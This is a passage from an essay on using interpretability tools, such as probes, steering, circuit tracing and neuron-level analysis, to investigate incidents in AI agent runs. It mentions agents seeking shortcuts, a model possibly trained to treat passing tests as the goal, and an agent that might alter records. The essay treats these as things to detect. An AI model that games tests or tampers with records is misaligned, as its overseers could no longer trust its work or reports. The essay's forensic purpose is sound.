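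Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other methods, as when they found the faulty training data behind the Russian replies.

An unexplained reading can still be useful if someone has measured its error rates. Suppose a probe detects 80% of the steps where an agent is looking for a shortcut and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one step in ten really involves a shortcut, the probability that a flagged step does is

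(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

That is good enough for choosing where to look, but not for judging a single step. The error rates may also change in new conditions. The steering direction for the web agent became less effective when researchers changed only the format of the action list. Knowing the mechanism might have let them predict this instead of having to test each new format.

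Circuit tracing isn't conclusive either, because its graphs need to be checked by intervention. For many purposes, it is enough to edit the content of an internal reading and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### The case for understanding the whole network

Critics of full reverse-engineering say it has produced too little for the effort. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that even Nanda, a founding figure of the field, thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. A commenter on the DeepMind post defends the work by arguing that nobody could have named the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries in advance. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity, but it gives no particular reason to expect success with neural networks.

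In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped found circuit research, offers a testable explanation for the field's poor returns. Cammarata argues that researchers wrongly accepted that networks mix unrelated concepts (superposition), and so spent years training dictionaries to separate those concepts instead of studying the networks themselves.

Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

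The essay also reports preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, that treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, and about 7% had two related ones. Many apparent mixtures were natural extensions of an earlier role. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen and on what counts as one job.

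A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more exact measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

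Both of these come from the same company, so a study by Anthropic Fellows is a valuable separate check. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, helping to produce "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

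This, together with Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, strengthens the case for tracing circuits without first training transcoders. J Bostock raises that possibility in a comment on *David Africa's Shortform* (2026).

For long runs, however, the dictionary is only part of the work. If a model uses 400,000 neurons per token, keeping the strongest 7.8% still leaves about 31,000 readings per token, or 31 billion for a million tokens. The new results also concern MLP neurons, so they don't solve how to trace attention. Cammarata expects AI agents to run experiments on a large scale, which may reduce the human labour faster than anything else.

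Anyone investigating an incident now should not wait for these advances, but preparing for them is worthwhile. Developers can save the exact input for each turn and keep the model version available so that investigators can recompute the activations later. Better tools would not have helped in the Hugging Face case without the model.

### Matching the method to the question

Looking deeper is worthwhile when the remaining explanations call for different responses. In the invoicing run, a developer who only wants to undo the edit can compare the files. A developer who is considering rewriting the comment in the tax file can rerun the agent without that comment to see whether it made a difference. The team that trained the model may need to know whether training taught it to treat passing tests as the goal, which justifies internal readings and a search of the training data.

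| Question | Cheapest adequate method | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Compare files, server logs and tool records | The agent could have altered the records; look for copies it couldn't reach |
| Where did the run go wrong? | Have an assistant search the transcript, then read the original steps | Several steps seem equally likely; restart the agent before and after each |
| What did the model represent at that step? | Use a tested probe for a known concept, or a natural language autoencoder for an open question | The conclusion depends on the reading; repeat it on matched controls |
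| Which part of the context caused the action? | Change or remove that part and rerun the agent many times | The agent reacts to the edit itself, or several passages make the same point |
| Did something the model represented cause the action? | Strengthen or weaken that representation and rerun, with random changes as a control | The change affects many other behaviours too; try individual features or neurons |
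| How did that influence reach the action? | Build an attribution graph for one token in a shortened context, then test it by intervention | The graph has large errors or leaves out how attention selected its sources |
| Why does the model tend to act this way? | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Several sources are plausible; retrain without the suspected examples |
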